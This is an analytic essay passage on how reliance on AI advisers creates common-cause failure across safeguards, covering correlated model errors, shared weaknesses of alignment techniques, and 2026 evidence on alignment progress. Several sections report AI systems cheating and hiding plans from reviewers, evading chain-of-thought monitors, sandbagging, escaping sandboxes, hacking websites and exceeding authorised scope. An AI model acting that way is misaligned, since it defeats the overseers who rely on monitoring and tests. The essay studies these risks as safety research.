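An untrustworthy AI adviser could be dangerous without causing a catastrophe itself if it weakened the safeguards that people already have. The coverage calculations left this out because they assumed that any AI system that did not cause an existential catastrophe would lower the other risks as intended.

Existing dangers have largely separate safeguards. Laboratory inspectors and vaccine makers reduce the risk of a pandemic, while arms inspectors and hotlines between governments reduce the risk of nuclear war. A careless laboratory inspector does not make the hotlines less reliable. But if all these people relied on the same AI adviser, a single flaw in it could disable many safeguards at once. This is a better objection to concentrating risk than saying that one large risk is worse than ten small ones, because keeping safeguards separate protects people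 in a way that keeping risks separate does not.

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that harm follows only if all of them fail. Its value depends on how often they fail together.

### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides humanity's protection into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. As in Howes's model, the chance of extinction is the product of the chances that a catastrophe gets past each layer in turn.

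One of their examples is a terrorist group that releases an engineered virus. Governments can try to prevent this by combating extremism and restricting dangerous information. Health agencies can respond if the virus gets out anyway, and they will achieve much more by noticing the outbreak early, because epidemics grow exponentially. To kill everyone, the virus would still have to reach isolated peoples, submarine crews and anyone in a shelter. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, lists geographic isolation and self-sufficiency in food among the most common sources of resilience, although no place on Earth is resilient against every kind of catastrophe.

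Police, hospitals and island farmers can all fail, but usually for different reasons. In an AI catastrophe, they could all fail for the same reason. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider an AI agent that unexpectedly learns very fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. Nobody prevents this because nobody knows the system is capable of it. There is little time to respond because one improvement makes the system far more powerful. Resilience may fail too, since an agent can search for survivors and anticipate what they will do, which a virus can't.

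Relying on an AI adviser could give pandemic defences a shared weakness of this kind. Suppose each of the three layers has a 10% chance of failing, so the risk of extinction is 0.1%. In any layer where people use the adviser, the chance of failure falls to 5% if the adviser is trustworthy and rises to 50% if it isn't. An untrustworthy adviser might overlook suspicious DNA orders, dismiss the first cases as influenza and recommend running down food stocks. The last column of the table gives the highest chance of the adviser being untrustworthy at which people are no worse off using it.

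| Layers using the adviser | Risk if it is trustworthy | Risk if it is not | Average risk if there is a 1% chance that it is not | Largest acceptable chance that it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | – |
| One | 0.05% | 0.5% | 0.055% | 11% |
| Two | 0.025% | 2.5% | 0.050% | 3% |
| Three | 0.0125% | 12.5% | 0.137% | 0.7% |

With a 1% chance that the adviser is untrustworthy, using it in two layers halves the risk, but using it in all three makes people worse off than never consulting it. If each layer instead had its own adviser, with an independent 1% chance of being untrustworthy, the average risk would be only 0.016%. The objection is therefore much weaker if different AI systems fail independently.

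Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interactions between layers, but they warn against storing plans for a power cut on a computer, which nobody could use without power. A plan for dealing with untrustworthy AI would be just as useless if people needed the same AI to carry it out.

### The arithmetic of common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Two smoke alarms can fail this way if they share a power supply.

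Suppose that each safeguard fails 10% of the time, and that one failure in ten comes from a cause that disables every safeguard. The shared cause then strikes 1% of the time. When it doesn't, each safeguard has an independent 1 in 11 chance of failing for reasons of its own. The chance that all *n* safeguards fail together is therefore

0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)ⁿ.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if one failure in ten is shared | All fail, if half of failures are shared |
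|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | One in ten billion | 1.0% | 5.0% |

As safeguards are added, even a fairly small shared cause soon accounts for almost all of the remaining risk. If one failure in ten is shared, going from three safeguards to ten lowers the chance of joint failure only from 1.07% to 1.00%. Keeping three safeguards and halving the chance of the shared cause would lower it to about 0.6%.

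This limits what an AI adviser could achieve by improving safeguards one at a time. If it eliminated every separate fault in three safeguards but left the shared cause alone, the chance of joint failure would again fall only to 1.00%. A chance of about 1 in 1,300 that the adviser would disable all three safeguards would cancel that benefit. Halving the shared cause would help much more, so people could accept a chance of about 1 in 200 that the adviser would disable all three.

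Existing safeguards already share some causes of failure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that even a regional war could weaken many defences by making international cooperation harder. Another shared cause is officials' fear of blame, which Shulman stressed in his account of COVID-19. If AI advice reduced that fear, it would strengthen several layers of defence at once, but a flaw in the advice could also weaken them all together. Assessing AI's effect therefore means weighing the shared weaknesses it would remove against the one it would add.

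### Knight and Leveson's experiment

People can easily overestimate how independent their safeguards are. Some software engineers hoped to make programs extremely reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the output most versions gave. If the versions failed independently, a majority would almost never be wrong.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this hope with 27 students at two American universities. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

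Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. The researchers' statistics imply that if the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults occurred at both universities. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but the cosine comparison is unreliable when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who work separately still get the same parts wrong.

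Voting still helped. The average program failed about 700 times in a million, according to *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, while groups of three that voted failed about 40 times. They would have failed about once if failures had been independent. Critics blamed the result on poor development methods, but Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had lower failure rates than those the critics had published. A NASA experiment with 20 programs also found that failures were not independent.

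In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI-written programs, using five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups never failed.

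Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. Similarly, if a government asks several AI advisers the same badly worded question, they may all give the same bad answer, however different they are.

### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

Consulting several copies of one model is not much better than consulting it once. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures errors in rough numerical estimates. Two estimates from the same model had errors with a correlation of about 0.91, compared with 0.59 for estimates from different models. If the average correlation is *r*, averaging *n* estimates is as useful as averaging

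*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. Thirty estimates from one model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent estimates, and thirty from different models are worth only about 1.7.

Copies can also act badly together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test in July, though these agents could message each other.

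Models from different companies often make the same mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Random choice is a low baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people fall for them too. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so better models may not give more independent advice.

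If most models make the same mistake, a majority vote will repeat it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models judging how sentences relate were worth only about two independent judges. By the formula above, adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6.

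A better voting rule can help somewhat. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) analysed 174,384 approve-or-reject votes by 28 models. Setting the number of approvals required according to the costs of different mistakes reduced losses by about 13% compared with a simple majority. But in the paper's mathematical model, shared errors leave some risk that majority voting can't remove, no matter how many members the committee has.

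For protection against catastrophe, the most important figure is how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Pairwise comparisons therefore seem to understate how often all the models fail together. However, the 5.2% estimate rests on only 17 problems, and any mistakes in the official answers would inflate it.

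None of these tests much resembles advising a government about war, but forecasting comes closer. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, but this exaggerates how alike they were. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast, so two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they worked independently.

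Spiro also looked for signs that people were picking up the models' errors. After he accounted for everyone learning more about the likely outcomes, forecasts on the website Metaculus did not move significantly towards the models' views following the release of ChatGPT. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence. Metaculus's combined human forecasts were also considerably more accurate than any of the three models' forecasts, so its users had little reason to copy the models. People who found AI more accurate than themselves might be less independent of it.

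Shared errors weaken Shulman's proposal that rival groups should build or audit separate models and check whether they agree. Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on has a 1.2% chance of being wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.46, the average Chen found among 15 models on a mixture of tests, the chance is 5.7%, which is still lower than the 10% for one model alone.

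Using one AI system to check another has the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because the judges accepted wrong answers they would also have given. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises a related concern about using similar models to write software, defend it and test it. The model that writes the software may introduce a flaw that neither of the others can detect.

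These studies mostly cover honest mistakes, so they give little indication of whether models from different companies would deceive people on the same occasions. Deception might be less correlated if it came from an unusual accident in one company's training, or more correlated if it came from methods that every company used.

### Weaknesses that alignment techniques share

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven alignment techniques, three of which fit easily into the way companies already train language models. One is RLHF. Another, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), replaces human judgements with those of a model guided by written principles. The third, weak-to-strong generalisation, trains a capable model under a weaker supervisor in the hope that it will surpass the supervisor.

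The other four are more varied. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering identifies and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems and uses the results to train a stronger one.

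Dung and Mai then consider seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

- Developers are unwilling to pay for it, or to accept a less capable system.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. This is called emergent misalignment.
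- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

In the table, "yes" means the condition could defeat the technique. "Unclear" means that Dung and Mai leave the question open or, in a few cases, that their table and text are inconsistent.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Pretence | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | New situations |
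|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Yes |

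The three techniques that are easiest to adopt share almost all their weaknesses. RLAIF is vulnerable to everything that could defeat RLHF, and also to collusion. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid many of these weaknesses but are expensive. Companies that fear falling behind may therefore not use them, though Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might.

They are also interested in combining debate with representation engineering, because the only weakness that clearly affects both is poor behaviour in new situations. (One passage describes representation engineering as vulnerable only to pretence, but another calls poor behaviour in new situations a key weakness of it.) Suppose each condition has an independent 5% chance of arising and always defeats the techniques vulnerable to it. RLHF would then fail about 23% of the time, and adding RLAIF would not help. If cost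 were no obstacle, debate and representation engineering would fail together only about 6% of the time.

That calculation is much more precise than the evidence. Dung and Mai count a condition as a weakness if it creates any non-negligible chance of failure, so two techniques with a "yes" in the same column may not fail on the same occasions. They describe their analysis as exploratory and say it covers only a sample of techniques and conditions. They also leave out other protections, such as monitoring AI systems after training. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice, or whether developers could combine it with the usual way of training language models.

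### What independent safeguards for AI would require

Advocates of concentration can reply that one problem may have several independent safeguards. A company could train a system to be honest, examine its internal workings and monitor it with a different system, while governments kept their own experts and the power to shut it down. An AI adviser would then be a single point of failure only if all these safeguards failed together. According to Dung and Mai, both OpenAI and Google DeepMind already appeal to defence in depth when they describe their approach to safety.

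This reply is good if the techniques fail independently. Ten independent techniques that each failed 10% of the time would be 100 million times less likely to all fail together than a single technique that failed 1% of the time would be to fail. But if one in ten of each technique's failures had a cause that made all ten fail, they would fail together about 1% of the time, which is no better than the single technique.

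Making safeguards independent takes deliberate work. Hiring separate teams was not enough in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and buying models from separate companies is unlikely to be enough either. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look systematically for ways components could fail together, then change the designs. But they also cite an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. For AI, a similar effort might mean choosing safeguards that rest on different assumptions.

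Proving that safeguards are independent is also very hard. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. To be 95% confident that two safeguards fail together less than once in a million trials, testers would need about three million trials without a joint failure. Nobody can run three million realistic trials of an AI system advising governments during a nuclear crisis. A deceptive system might also behave well whenever it detected a test. Unlike a random fault, it could look for situations in which several safeguards were weak at the same time.

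Each safeguard must also be able to prevent the harm by itself. A deception detector protects people only if someone will stop using the system when the alarm goes off, as developers have sometimes done after incidents. If every alarm goes to the same executive, and she has strong financial reasons to keep using the system, she is a common cause of failure too.

Some of the most useful safeguards may therefore be ones that don't involve AI at all, such as food stocks, paper records and officials who can still do their jobs without an AI adviser. They are less likely to share AI's flaws, and people understand them better. If the adviser in the pandemic example were trustworthy, using it in every layer would reduce the risk to 0.0125%, while keeping one layer free of it would reduce the risk only to 0.025%. But with even a 1% chance that the adviser was untrustworthy, keeping that layer free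 would cut the average risk by almost two-thirds.

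## How far alignment has yielded to effort so far

Using an AI adviser in every layer of a defence is sensible only if the adviser is very likely to be trustworthy, so much depends on whether alignment research is making untrustworthy systems rarer. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Researchers can now reduce many kinds of measurable misbehaviour quickly and with few resources, but developers have become less sure that their tests catch the misbehaviour that matters most.

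If alignment responds to effort, failure rates should fall without a matching loss of ability. A model that refuses every request would never help a criminal, but it would also be useless. Methods should also keep working on stronger models, since the AI advisers that governments might one day rely on do not exist yet. Researchers also need to agree roughly on how to measure success, because a falling failure rate is weak evidence of progress if it counts the wrong failures.

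### Ten failures that researchers can measure

The best evidence of progress comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents worked as alignment researchers on ten problems. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to users who are wrong), obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak, and reward hacking (exploiting the letter of a goal instead of doing what the user wants).

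For each problem, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model. One attempt took about 30 minutes of training on a single GPU. The agents then saw their scores on three to five benchmarks, read each other's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed. A method that raised a model's score from 40 to 70 out of 100 would have closed half the gap. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so closing 80% of the gap on one and 20% on another counted as 40%, and a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. They threw out any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also forbade the agents to copy good behaviour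 from a stronger model.

The agents made progress on all ten problems, closing 26% to 96% of the gap by Anthropic's account. For every problem, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods usually helped in Petri, a tool that puts models through simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Agents that trained against only one benchmark did not find methods that generalised.

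In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used an agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) found that agents outperformed people on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

The agents mostly refined techniques from the existing literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues required more novel ideas, the resulting method did much better in the Petri audit for power-seeking but worse for sycophancy. So automated research may not by itself supply the variety of approaches a field needs in case its favourite one can't work.

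### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. At roughly $4 an hour for each agent, the AI use cost about $130, not counting the GPUs. The researchers were each paid $150 an hour.

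Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents learned from every attempt. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who could run even one experiment might have noticed and fixed the flaw.

The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which inflates it. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Anthropic's most striking result is that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and humans closed 20%. But this compares the agents' best methods with the average of six people. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

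Anthropic's more modest reading is that AI could find promising methods for people to refine. Chen and colleagues tested one part of this by comparing 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, but all the agents had read the same survey of human research, so the result suggests only that they did not need a person to choose their starting point.

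### Aligning a stronger model

Most of these experiments used a strong model to align weak ones. Future developers may need to do the reverse, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten problems. Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8, which had received its full alignment training, closed 72%.

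The winning solution needed only about 2,400 training examples, so alignment of this kind appears to respond very well to effort. But Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise its score on the audit, while the released model's training had to cover much more than ten problems. The two models also had close scores, 156 and 158, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

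### Failures that have no benchmark

The version of the study on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Calling the failures "well-characterized" is more accurate, because tests already existed for all the failures in the study.

Other parts of alignment research have no agreed test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results people struggle to judge. AI agents doing this research could therefore make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that they had succeeded and might deploy the system, whereas they would know they had failed if the research produced no solution.

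Suppose a developer moves its whole research budget from people at $150 an hour to agents at $4 an hour. The budget now buys about 37 times as many hours, or roughly five doublings. Suppose also that each doubling removes a tenth of the remaining risk that research can reach. If research can reach all of the risk, 59% of it remains after five doublings. If half the risk comes from failures that nobody can measure, which research can't reach, about 80% remains. An hour of an agent's time may also be worth much less than an hour of a good researcher's, in which case even more risk would remain.

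Chen and colleagues add that measurable failures could become harder to fix. Some may appear only in tasks that last for days, so each experiment would be slow, and alignment could improve more slowly than capability. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. They mostly resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, but in a few cases they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The reviewer was another copy of Opus 4.8, so it may have had some of the same blind spots. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating, though the agents were not trying hard to hide it.

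The EA Forum essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work on alignment tests, including ways to detect scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing other aims. If people could tell that the new tests worked, this would shrink the part of the problem that researchers can't measure.

### Better behaviour that is harder to monitor

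OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. It was also less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. Astra is the more capable model, so misbehaviour appears to have fallen even as capability increased.

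But Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without getting caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to hide.

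Good results are harder to interpret when models are harder to monitor. Suppose an old model misbehaves in 10 tasks out of 1,000 and monitors catch nine of them. If a new model misbehaves in nine tasks and monitors catch half, the number of flags also halves, although behaviour has barely improved. Astra's monitors probably did not become that much less effective in ordinary use. Still, comparing the number of flags between two models is fair only if misbehaviour is about equally easy to detect in both.

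Some researchers expect the problem to get worse. Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which information passes repeatedly through the same layers. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. Progress on alignment can therefore reverse, because a supervision method that works today may fail when developers adopt a more efficient design.

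Later in September, OpenAI shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. Earlier that month, OpenAI had named staying within authorised scope as one of Astra's improvements. The tests caught the problem, and OpenAI acted on the results. But the episode is poor evidence that gains in one model carry over to the next.

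### Why Anthropic's risk rating got worse

In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new alignment concerns and referred to the "very low" risk rating of a more capable model, Fable 5. By 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the "low" rating.

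Yet Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit. These facts are compatible because the audit measures how a model behaves in simulated scenarios, while the rating also depends on how far Anthropic trusts such audits to predict behaviour elsewhere.

Anthropic defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation" that need not be observable, as quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Nobody can simply count cases of misalignment defined this way, so Anthropic has to infer from other evidence that dangerous cases are rare. Much of its argument depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving covertly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways this argument could fail: models might have stronger covert abilities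 or recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, and their abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale.

Mowshowitz agrees that the risk from current models is low, but he finds some of the supporting arguments weak. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a later review, he reports that Mythos 5.2 has stronger covert abilities than earlier models. Anthropic does not consider them strong enough to overturn its case, and the rating is still "low". He worries about judging each model by how it differs from the last, because a series of small changes could keep an argument in use after it had stopped being credible.

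Outside reviewers have had limited means to check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, although it made no redactions. They expect better terms in future. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* addressed a different question, whether AI systems that automate research could cause a catastrophe. It had concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". Experts therefore disagree about both how to collect the evidence and what it supports.

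It isn't even clear what testers should examine. Research on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. A good score for one agent might be only weak evidence about the hundreds of agents that a government ministry could be running.

### How many people work on alignment

The field has grown from a very small base. In his 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner estimated that the world had about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 people working to make machine learning more capable. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put technical AI safety at about 300 full-time workers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. The number in policy and other non-technical work rose from about 100 to 500.

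These estimates depend on who counts as a safety researcher, since someone who makes a chatbot more honest could also be classed as a product developer. Spending is even harder to estimate because the same computing power can serve both safety and product development. Still, some safety measures are expensive. For example, OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's external work that involves tools and describes the computing cost as significant.

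By McAleese's figures, the technical workforce doubled in three years. Knowing how much of the alignment problem that doubling had solved would give a direct measure of tractability, but the problem changed in the meantime because developers replaced the models of 2022 with far more capable ones. Even real progress could fail to reduce the risk if capability grew faster. According to Mowshowitz, METR recently estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. Alignment researchers can use the same tools, but they will keep up only if their work is as easy to automate.

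### The training pauses of 2026

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Axios reported a two-week pause in training for deployment. OpenAI said many projects would stay paused for longer, until it had moved them into more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment work.

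The new defences soon failed. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

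The outside organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

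Both pauses produced better containment, which limits what a misaligned system can do, but they are much weaker evidence about alignment itself. Eleven days is long enough to patch software, but probably not to find the cause of a model's tendency to leave its sandbox and train that tendency out. Bostrom's case for pausing before deployment assumes months or years of work on the finished system.

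### Whether small failures teach enough

People who are hopeful about alignment expect developers to learn from incidents as other industries have. Aircraft manufacturers and airlines, for example, change their designs and procedures after investigators study crashes and near misses. Similarly, in 2026 OpenAI's incidents led to stricter isolation, and Anthropic added scenarios modelled on real incidents to its alignment tests. If AI improves gradually, the first systems to behave in a new and dangerous way should be too weak to do irreparable harm, and developers can correct them before building stronger ones.

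Yudkowsky and Soares reject this reasoning. They argue that researchers have to develop their methods on systems that could not take over the world, and that the methods must then work the first time on a system that could. That system would be in a different situation because an attempt to take over might succeed. If the methods failed then, nobody would be left to investigate.

Success so far does little to settle this disagreement. Suppose there is a 20% chance that present methods will stop working once AI systems can reliably tell when someone is testing them. Good results on today's weaker systems leave that probability at 20%, because the methods would perform equally well on those systems either way. A more demanding test could change it. If methods that will carry over have a 90% chance of passing, and methods that won't have a 30% chance, a pass lowers the probability to about 8%.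 Experiments on models that already recognise tests, or that can hide their behaviour, are therefore much more informative than further benchmark gains on small models.

The hopeful view also requires people to notice the small failures. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had hacked three real websites during evaluations, and that the company found out only in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. On the other hand, tests revealed Astra's ability to evade monitors before anyone had reported a disaster from it. This is how gradual learning is supposed to work, provided companies respond by making models easier to monitor.

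The 1954 test of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb supports both sides. American scientists expected a yield of about 6 megatons but got 15, because a form of lithium they had assumed would be inert took part in the reaction. Years of successful tests had not prepared them for this, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. But the scientists could find and correct the mistake, since even a bomb two and a half times as powerful as expected could not destroy the world. The dispute about AI is largely over whether its first comparable surprise will be as limited.

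### The record on nuclear weapons and pandemics

People have had much longer to work on reducing other dangers, such as nuclear war. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their governments. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade or so, but only nine have them today. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

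Luck also played a part. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Going 81 years without nuclear war doesn't prove that the risk is small. The world's chance of getting through that period would have been about 44% if the risk of war were 1% each year, and about 8% if it were 3%. The record is therefore evidence against a yearly risk of 3%, but hardly any evidence against 1%.

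Work on infectious disease has produced at least one complete solution. Vaccination campaigns eradicated smallpox, and the last natural case was in 1977. In 1978 the virus infected and killed a woman who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England, after which most laboratories that still had samples gave them up. Health agencies also contained SARS in 2003 after about 8,000 cases. Much still went wrong with COVID-19, even though health agencies had decades of experience with outbreaks and scientists identified the virus quickly.

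Alignment has no comparable record. AI chatbots have been widely used only since the end of 2022, and each new generation has partly changed the problem. The claim that people already manage the separate risks is therefore a fair objection to concentrating risk in alignment, but it is strongest for nuclear war and natural pandemics, which Ord considers much smaller existential risks than engineered pandemics. Nobody has decades of practice against a pathogen designed to defeat vaccines and quarantines, and the first serious attempt to use one could leave people no chance to learn from it.

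## How to divide effort between alignment and other risks

Each additional unit of effort should go to the problem where it would remove the most existential risk. That may not be alignment, even if misaligned AI is the largest risk, because further work on a problem usually removes less risk once people have finished the easier parts. For example, if the next unit would remove more risk in pandemic defence than in alignment, it should go to pandemic defence. Effort is best divided when the last unit spent on each problem removes the same amount of risk.

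### An example with ten units of effort

Suppose the risk from misaligned AI is 10%, and every four units of effort on alignment halve it. All other existential risks together come to 4%, and every two units of effort halve them. Funders have ten units to spend. If *x* units go to alignment, the total risk is approximately

10% × 2^(−*x*/4) + 4% × 2^(−(10 − *x*)/2).

Adding the two risks slightly overstates the total, but here the error is always less than a tenth of a percentage point.

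Effort initially reduces risk more when spent on alignment, so the first 1.3 units should all go there. At that point the two problems offer equal returns, and to keep them equal, funders should put two of every three further units into alignment, because halving alignment risk takes twice as much effort as halving the other risk. Alignment ends up with about 7.1 units.

| Units for alignment | Units for other risks | AI risk left | Other risks left | Total |
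|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 4.2% | 0.7% | 4.9% |
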